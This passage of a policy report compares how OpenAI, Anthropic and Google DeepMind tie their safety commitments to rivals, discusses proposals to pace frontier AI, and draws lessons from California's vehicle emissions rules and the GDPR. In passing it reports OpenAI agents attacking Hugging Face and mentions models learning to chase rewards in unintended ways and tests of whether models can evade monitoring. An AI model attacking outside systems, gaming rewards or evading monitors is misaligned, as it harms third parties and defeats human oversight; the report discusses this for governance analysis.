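OpenAI summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements" when it announced the new version, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that summary. The full clause is narrower than the summary.

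A different passage in the framework gives OpenAI more freedom. Before OpenAI releases any dangerous model, an internal safety group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the dangerous models that other companies have released and how well those companies have protected them. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing anything.

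### Anthropic: what it will do alone and what it asks of everyone

In May 2025, Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. It completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and turned some protections into recommendations for the whole industry, but had not lowered any protection already in place.

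Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still separates what Anthropic plans to do about each dangerous ability, whatever its rivals do, from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for all developers that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
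|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters and access controls | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend today's protections to more uses; advise governments on detecting threats early | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security against theft |
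| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams | Pursue experimental security projects, log all critical AI development, and publish risk reports that outsiders review | Make the case even for attackers backed by leading states and for malicious employees, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet both its own plan and the recommendation. In the last, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees". The gap between its plans and the recommendations grows as models become more dangerous, which is also when the safeguards cost most.

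An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. In the third situation, if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, though it may not delay a model.

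The appendix does not promise a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which seems a likely situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause at any time. If Anthropic justifies going ahead in a high-risk industry partly by pointing to the risks that others create, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve.

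### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, it presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt the framework's measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation was broader than OpenAI's and had no comparable list of conditions.

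The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups. The new standard builds on Level 2 of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, while Anthropic's recommendations for the most dangerous models correspond roughly to Level 4. Frontier Risk considers the update an improvement but notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

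### Whether the law can enforce these policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep these policies separate from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. Anthropic covers SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". A regulator would probably start with the compliance documents, so the competitor clauses mostly qualify promises that no authority could easily enforce.

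Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do could matter in California. SB 53 lets a developer loosen the safety framework the law requires if it publishes a justification, and a company could cite a rival's weaker safeguards as its reason.

### Why a careful company might want such a clause

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models, and with it much of its influence over the industry and governments. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

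OpenAI argues that its refusal to help someone build a weapon prevents less harm once a rival has released a model that will help anyone do so. This is true even if OpenAI loses no customers by refusing.

The two arguments concern different terms in the acceptance rule given earlier, b > c + (1 − q)d. OpenAI argues that b, the benefit of a safeguard, falls when a rival goes without it. Anthropic's argument is mostly about d, the ground a company loses to rivals that the standard does not bind. If a filter loses a company little business, d is low and the filter can be worth having even if no rival has one. A long delay has a high d and is worth accepting only if q, the share of rivals held to the same delay, is large. Anthropic's two lists roughly follow this division, separating the safeguards it can adopt alone from those it can't.

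Two of the situations in its appendix also fit the rule. When Anthropic is far ahead, d is small for a while, so Anthropic can wait. When every competitor is careful, q is 1. But Anthropic's condition is stricter than the rule requires, because the second promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless, however many others are careful.

### How companies could use each other as an excuse

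The obvious objection is that every developer can point to another. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 5%, and four other companies then relax their own safeguards. If each adds half a percentage point, each can argue that its change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Together they have raised it from 5% to 7%. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, because a company following it could not become less careful than the least careful developer. But if a whole industry followed the same rule, it could end up only slightly more careful than that developer. DeepSeek's release tiers have a similar weakness.

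If two companies each promise to adopt a strict safeguard once the other has it, both could be sincere and neither might act. Each also needs to know what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its three situations applies, and published safety frameworks are poor. Disclosure laws could help companies learn what their rivals are doing, even if the laws set no minimum standard.

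Some critics object to the strategy behind the clauses. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers and competitors copy them. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that the practices it wants them to copy are still inadequate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the argument that a careful company must keep up whatever the consequences.

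The clauses are still more useful than an absolute promise that a company would quietly abandon under pressure. Legislators can use them to see which safeguards need a common rule. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every relevant developer's case for safety, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Slowing down without waiting for rivals

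In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did more for safety on their own than their competitor clauses would suggest. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some work on its most advanced models and rebuilt the computer systems it trains them on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

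OpenAI also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training more fully. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slowed releases and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

None of this depended on a rival doing the same. But OpenAI had just suffered a public failure and faced possible lawsuits and new laws, so it had unusually strong reasons of its own to be careful. The episode is weaker evidence of what it would do if the danger fell mainly on other people.

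Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days.

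Anthropic proposes a wait four to six times as long as its own 14 days when everyone must accept it, which gives a rough idea of how much its willingness depends on its rivals. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen it, and people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company can check the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date.

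### The proposals for shared limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk also responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

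On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures meaning better predictions. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply (Mint, *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*).

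Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. They did not say who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit anyway.

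Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit because it captures only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity figure.

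IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. "Loss" is another way of expressing perplexity, and the capability score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. He added that a limit on the first stage of training would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would combine capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a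 waiting period before a company uses a model to build its successor.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. Most of these models would therefore not count as frontier models in California. A limit on computing power can evidently miss capable models.

Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply would bind anyone. A company could withdraw from common limits without penalty, as it could from the White House Accord. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to pass his plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's article, sets out principles for the legislation. Besides the waiting period, he proposes compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, tests by government or licensed assessors,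 evaluators with employee-like access to each company, and safety conditions that developers must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that, under the plan, the government could block models it considered unsafe. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because one company's withdrawal could endanger the public.

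### What the proposals would mean for Chinese developers

Altman and Brockman's article does not mention Chinese companies, and an American law of the kind Amodei wants would not bind a developer that worked and sold only in China. To hold those developers back, Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and do more to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models' outputs.

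These controls would reduce d in the acceptance rule instead of raising q. American developers would lose less by slowing down because their unregulated rivals would be less able to overtake them. The controls would also protect Anthropic's business, so its support for them is not purely evidence of concern about safety. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, and concludes that the United States could probably regulate its developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

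After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

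The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The agreement concerns armed forces, so even if both governments honour it, it would not require DeepSeek or OpenAI to test a model before release. An incident channel could eventually help each side learn whether the other's developers were being careful, but it does not increase the share of rivals bound by a safety standard.

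### Supporting regulation and supporting a bill

A company that says AI needs rules commits itself to little until someone proposes a specific one. OpenAI, for example, now wants common limits and outside evaluators, but it opposed SB 1047. Anthropic has been more consistent, though it also got most of the changes it wanted in California.

Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not whether it wanted to pass, block or amend them. Letters to legislators and committee lists of supporters are better evidence because they record a company's position on a specific text. But they leave out private conversations, and a company can let a trade group oppose a bill while saying nothing itself.

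Amodei's November proposal is more specific than a general statement of support, but he calls it an early outline, and it lacks the definitions and penalties that companies usually fight over. It still contains several commitments that Anthropic would find awkward to abandon. Under the proposal, the government could stop a model, states could pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Anthropic had not endorsed the shutdown power proposed in California, but Amodei has now accepted a similar power in principle, at least for the federal government.

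He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which sounds close to their position. It is unclear from that statement whether OpenAI would accept a legal ban that let officials decide what counts as too powerful.

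## Vehicle emissions: how California's limits spread

California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, and the California effect is named after its car rules. The rules have existed for about 60 years, long enough to see how far they spread and how carmakers responded.

### Why California may set its own limits

Southern California had severe smog in the 1950s, and the state wrote its own exhaust rules. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard. They said separate state standards would put an undue economic strain on the industry, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

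Congress largely agreed and barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California's representatives won an exception. Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, the federal government must normally waive the ban for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966. Only California had. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now decides on each waiver, and the U.S. Code's *State standards* (2021) gives it three grounds for refusing:

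- California was arbitrary in finding that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones;
- the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- they conflict with the Act's section on federal standards, which deals with matters such as feasibility and lead time.

In 1977 Congress added Section 177, which allows a state with an approved clean-air plan to adopt California's limits if it copies them exactly and gives carmakers at least two years' notice. In 1990 Congress barred these states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian versions. So a carmaker faces at most two sets of limits, however many states copy California.

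By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Together with California, they account for about 40% of new car registrations. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* gives a later count of 19, which may include California.

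### From California to the whole country

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, approved a low-emission vehicle programme. Its main limit covered non-methane organic gases, which help form smog. A carmaker could sell a mix of dirtier and cleaner cars as long as the average across its sales met that year's limit. For ordinary cars, the limit fell from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003, a cut of 75%. A company that sold equal numbers of cars emitting 0.125 and 0.075 grams per mile would have averaged 0.1, meeting the 1999 limit of 0.113 but not the 2000 limit of 0.073.

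New York began applying California's exhaust rules with model year 1993, Massachusetts with 1995, and Vermont, Maine and Pennsylvania by 2001, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards* (2022). The same table shows that Californians buy 11% of the country's new cars, and adding these five states brings the total to almost 24%.

The limits then reached the rest of the country through a bargain. California's programme had also required large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars, and the batteries weren't ready. In 1996 California dropped the quota for 1998 to 2002. In exchange, the seven carmakers it covered agreed to sell low-emission cars nationwide several years before federal law could require them. The resulting federal programme,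 set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, was voluntary. It covered the Northeast from model year 1999 and the whole country from 2001.

Federal standards kept moving towards California's. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, a trade group for makers of emission-control equipment, says that new federal rules beginning in 2017 let carmakers meet one set of standards in all 50 states for the first time. That was 27 years after California approved its programme.

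California's greenhouse gas limits became federal policy sooner. A 2002 state law led to rules that would cut new cars' emissions by about 30% by 2016. At least nine other states had copied the rules by 2006, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards*. The EPA refused the waiver in 2008, the only time it has refused one outright. But in April 2010 the federal government adopted matching standards, according to the *State and Local Policy Database* of the energy-efficiency research group ACEEE.

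### Why carmakers came to prefer one design

Carmakers choose engines years in advance and need long production runs to keep costs down. They had to build the cleaner car for California anyway, so Congress reasoned in 1977 that selling it in more states would not burden them much.

Whether a company makes one design or two depends partly on how many states have copied California. In an invented example, a company sells a million cars a year in the United States. Maintaining a separate, dirtier design costs it $40 million a year but saves $50 on each dirtier car it sells. If only California has the strict limit, the company can sell the dirtier car to the other 89% of its customers and save $44.5 million, so it keeps both designs. If states with 40% of sales have the limit, the saving falls to $30 million and the company does better with one clean design.

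Carmakers sold separate Californian and federal versions of their cars for decades, so the saving from a single design was evidently not large enough by itself to spread California's rules quickly. Their spread also depended on copying by other states, the 1996 bargain and changes in federal law.

Carmakers resisted the electric-car quota much harder than the exhaust limits. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion developing emission-free cars. In 1990 the regulator expected batteries to add $1,350 to the price of a car, but by 2000 its staff estimated the extra cost of an electric car fit for motorways at about $20,000. Carmakers and dealers sued, and a federal judge blocked the quota in 2002. California settled the next year by letting companies meet much of the quota with a small number of fuel-cell cars.

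The industry had also called the exhaust limits infeasible, but it then cut emissions by more than expected. If regulators had believed every such complaint, the air would have been dirtier. But the industry was right about batteries at the time, so dismissing every complaint would have been an expensive mistake.

### Whether the effect crosses borders

In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) tested whether strict car standards also spread between countries. They scored up to 147 countries on a scale based on the EU's exhaust standards, leaving out EU members and most other rich countries. A country scored 0 if it had no standard or one weaker than Euro 1, the EU's 1992 standard, and 4 if it enforced the equivalent of Euro 4.

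For each country, they multiplied its exports of cars and car parts to each market by that market's score and added the results. A country that sold $2 billion of cars to a market scoring 5 and $1 billion to one scoring 1 would get 11. They also measured how much foreign companies had invested in each country's car industry. They allowed for income and the number of cars on the road and, in some tests, for city populations and general openness to trade and investment.

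Countries that scored higher on the export measure had stricter standards in 2008. A rise of one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a large difference between countries, was associated with 90% higher odds of having a standard one step stricter. This would be equivalent to a chance of about 66% instead of 50%. The same rise in foreign investment was associated with 45% higher odds, equivalent to a chance of about 59% instead of 50%.

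The finding on exports is more reliable than the one on investment. It held when Perkins and Neumayer followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which ruled out explanations based on lasting differences between countries. The investment finding did not hold in that analysis, though the data had many gaps. In the 2008 comparison, it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for general openness.

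Vogel's theory predicts that exporters will want stricter rules at home, and German carmakers are an example. In the 1980s they already built cleaner cars for the American market, which strengthened their government's support for stricter European rules. The carmakers accepted a binding standard partly because it also applied to their European competitors, some of which it put at a disadvantage.

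The study cannot show how often this happened, since governments may also have copied their export markets without any lobbying. It covers only product rules in one industry. It found that most developing countries copied the EU's standards, not American ones, so much of what it measured was the Brussels effect.

A country that tightens its rules may also gain access to better technology. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins estimated in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology* (2015) that tightening by one Euro step increases the inflow of emission-control patents by around 14%. The inflow depended on how close two countries' standards were.

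### China's two models

China based its exhaust limits on Europe's, adopting the equivalent of Euro 1 around 2000 and the later stages after a delay. Foreign investment is a better explanation for this than pressure from exporters, because Volkswagen and other foreign companies built many of China's cars through joint ventures and already had the technology to meet the limits. Pressure from exporters is unlikely because China exported very few cars then.

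China borrowed from California's rules for electric cars. In 2017 it adopted a system in which large carmakers had to earn credits for electric and plug-in cars, or buy credits from other companies. Each carmaker needed credits equal to 10% of its conventional car volume in 2019 and 12% in 2020. One car could earn several credits, depending largely on its range. If each electric car earned four credits, a company selling 100,000 conventional cars would have needed only 2,500 electric ones to reach 10%.

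Foreign carmakers' associations asked China to delay and soften the plan, and the government postponed the first target by a year. Carmakers' preference for a single design therefore did little to bring this rule to China. The government wanted a domestic electric-car industry and saw California's credits as a way to build one. A rule can spread this way even when the firms it binds don't want it.

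### How carmakers split in 2019

The first Trump administration planned to weaken the federal greenhouse gas standards, and in 2019 it withdrew a waiver that California had held since 2013. That July, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep cutting emissions nationwide. In October, General Motors, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and several other carmakers joined a court case on the federal government's side.

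The deal gave the four companies certainty, because they could plan for one nationwide target, cutting emissions by about 3.7% a year, and would already have acceptable terms if California won in court. They did not insist that their rivals accept the same terms, which makes this a fairly rare case of firms accepting a strict standard while competitors stayed free of it. But part of the deal's appeal was that it required slower cuts than the Obama administration's rules, which were then in force.

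The other group said it wanted one national standard set by the federal government. Fiat Chrysler and General Motors earned much of their profit from pickups and large sport utility vehicles, so they had more to gain from weak limits. Toyota's position is harder to explain, because it led the world in hybrids, but it had invested less in battery cars, which California's quota favoured.

General Motors left the case in November 2020, within weeks of Joe Biden's election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed early in 2021. Over that period, the government changed while the companies' factories stayed almost the same. The EPA restored the waiver in its *Reconsideration of a Previous Withdrawal of a Waiver of Preemption* (2022).

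### The revocation of 2025

California's next rules, Advanced Clean Cars II, would have phased out sales of new petrol cars by 2035. The EPA granted a waiver for them in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. The new administration sent this waiver and two for trucks to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent federal rules by simple majority. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers are not rules, but Congress cancelled all three anyway. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California sued.

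Exactly a year later the EPA declared that four older waivers, the earliest from 2009, were rules too, and sent them to Congress. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* reports that on 2 September 2026 a federal judge blocked the move and ordered the agency to restore the waivers' earlier status. In October the administration asked an appeals court to reverse her ruling, according to Goldberg's *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (2026). In a separate case, the federal government argues that a limit on greenhouse gases is a fuel economy rule, which states may not make. If the Supreme Court eventually agreed, California could not set any greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

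California's older limits remain in force for now. Grist calls them the country's most important policy on vehicle emissions because Congress has abolished the penalties for breaking federal fuel economy standards. The administration has also weakened those standards. For the next five years they require less than American cars achieved in 2021, according to the California Attorney General's Office, which announced a lawsuit against the standards in *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback of Fuel Economy* (2026).

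The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade group, had urged Congress to cancel the phase-out, and afterwards it wanted predictability. California was letting companies certify new cars under its older rules, its cancelled rules or the federal rules, but warned that it might later punish companies that had followed only the older rules. In *Emergency Regulations* (2025), the group asked the state to rule this out and, if the state won in court, to wait until at least the second full model year before applying new rules. The group did not oppose California's plan to bring back its older smog limits, though it noted that federal limits from 2027 would generally be at least as strict.

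In a 2023 pact, several truck makers promised to follow California's truck rules even if a court struck them down. By 2025 the legal threat behind that promise had weakened, and Daimler Truck and others sued to escape the pact. That October, a judge granted part of what they asked for. The federal government is also trying to stop California from enforcing its truck rules, according to Chiem's *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules* (2026).

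Most carmakers have said little about whether they will keep to California's cancelled targets. Mark Reuss, the president of General Motors, said in autumn 2026 that the company was moving more slowly on electric cars but had invested in the designs because "the whole world is moving that way". Companies with customers abroad have to plan for more than US federal policy.

### What carries over to AI

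Cars are sold and registered in a particular place, so a state can keep out those that fail its limits. An AI model can run in a data centre anywhere. Pressure towards a single car design also helped California's exhaust limits spread, and an AI rule doesn't create that pressure if developers can meet it with a regional filter or setting.

Requirements to test AI models could spread more easily than exhaust limits did, if other governments ask for the same tests. A carmaker has to pay for a catalytic converter on every car, so extending a strict limit to another state raises its costs, whereas a developer can reuse its test results.

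The exhaust limits were also easy to copy because they were numbers. New York could adopt 0.075 grams per mile and know that it was requiring the same thing as California. SB 53 lets each developer choose the contents of its safety plan, so it doesn't give other states a common measure to adopt.

Section 177 could be a model for a compromise over preempting state AI laws. Congress could let one state set stricter rules than federal law and let other states adopt only those same rules, so that developers never faced more than two sets. The two years' notice required under section 177 would be far too long for AI, since developers release several generations of models in that time. California would also have a weaker claim to special treatment than it had over smog, which was a local problem, because the harm from an AI catastrophe would not be confined to the state.

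In 2019, carmakers faced two sets of emissions rules, California's and the federal government's. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler still went to court for a single federal standard, at a time when the federal government was planning a weaker one. Their record gives some reason to doubt that every AI developer that objects to a patchwork of state laws would accept two sets of rules, even though two should be tolerable if the patchwork is its only objection.

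## Data protection: how far the EU's privacy law became a world standard

People who expect the EU's AI rules to spread often cite its privacy law, the GDPR, as the precedent. The GDPR is a closer parallel to AI regulation than car exhaust rules are, because it governs software companies, including most of those that now develop AI. It has applied since 2018, so researchers have had time to study which companies followed it outside Europe and what it cost.

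Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. It should collect only the data it needs, and people can ask it to show, correct or delete what it holds about them. The law covers companies based in the EU wherever their users live. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before the GDPR, the maximum was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country.

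### Governments that passed similar laws

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* gives a lower figure. Part of the gap may be laws that governments have passed but not yet applied. India, for example, passed its law in 2023 and only recently issued the rules to bring it into force.

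Neither count measures the GDPR's influence. Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973, and most of the 172 countries had one before the GDPR took effect. Greenleaf's average of 5.4 new countries a year since 2020 adds up to only about 30 of the 172.

The GDPR has probably had more influence on countries that were updating older laws. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* found that 12 countries adopted their first data privacy laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded that revisions of existing laws had become more important than first laws. In December 2024, for instance, Albania replaced its 2008 law with one explicitly aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA. Unlike most countries, though, Albania hopes to join the EU, which gave it a reason to copy EU law.

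Another motive, which CEPA mentions, is to keep data flowing to and from Europe. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the European Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country whose privacy law it considers adequate. A government that copies the GDPR may therefore save its companies a lot of paperwork. Foreign governments get no comparable reward for copying the AI Act, so the number of countries with GDPR-style laws is a poor guide to how many will copy it.

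### What China and California changed

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, borrows much of the GDPR's structure. It requires a legal ground for using personal data, gives people similar rights, and applies to foreign companies that serve or analyse people in China. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in June 2018 and strengthened by voters in 2020, adopted the GDPR's rights to see and delete data but does not require a legal ground for using it.

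| | EU: GDPR | China: Personal Information Protection Law | California: Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company may use personal data | On one of six legal grounds, including consent and legitimate interest | On a similar list of grounds, without legitimate interest | Generally after giving notice, but consumers can stop it selling or sharing their data |
| Sending data abroad | To countries with adequate laws, or with safeguards such as standard contracts | After a state security assessment, or with a standard contract or certification; some exemptions | No general restriction |
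| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | A few thousand dollars per violation |

China also used the law to protect national security and the state's control over data. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that hold large amounts of personal data must store that data in China. Companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force, and the government can blacklist foreign organisations whose use of data harms national security. In 2024, China eased its rules on sending data abroad, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*. A company that follows the GDPR everywhere already has systems for showing people their data and deleting it, but still needs separate arrangements to store data in China.

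California's privacy act came from a different bargain, in which legislators passed it within days to persuade campaigners to withdraw a stricter proposal from the November ballot. Technology companies disliked the bill but did little to stop it, because the alternative was stricter and, if passed by voters, would have been harder to amend.

### Whether companies gave Americans European terms

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so American companies could have offered European protections only to Europeans. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) hand-coded the privacy policies of 177 firms from before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for American and European users.

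The cost of running two systems seems to explain much of this. Companies were more likely to extend a protection to Americans if it was cheap to provide. They did not seem to act out of fear that a European regulator would punish them if the American policy applied to a European.

The strongest predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. In NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers, Marotta-Wurgler suggested that staff in Europe persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. Bradford's theory, which is mostly about costs and markets, barely covers this kind of internal persuasion. It could also matter for AI, since OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice.

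In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter examined the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages and found that most US online services gave Europeans more protection than Americans. He concluded that the cost of keeping two standards might matter less than scholars commonly assume.

The samples differ, but both findings could be right. A company can publish one policy for everybody that includes a section giving Europeans extra rights. The 75% figure would then overstate how many companies treat the two groups equally. Davis also noted that many American policies fell short of the GDPR, as did some European ones.

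### What websites did

A company may not do what its privacy policy promises. Peukert and colleagues measured what websites actually did by counting how many outside domains each one contacted when someone opened its home page. Websites contact these domains to load advertisements, videos and tools that analyse visitors, and the domains' owners can use the contact to collect personal data. Some also place cookies, small files that let them recognise the same device later.

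Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the sites by their owners' location and by whether the sites served European visitors, then estimated the change immediately after the GDPR took effect, allowing for existing trends.

| Location of website | Visitors | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
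|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row directly tests the Brussels effect. The websites in it, about 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change, but they still contacted 2.2% fewer outside domains. They had contacted about 15 each, so the cut was equivalent to one domain for every three websites.

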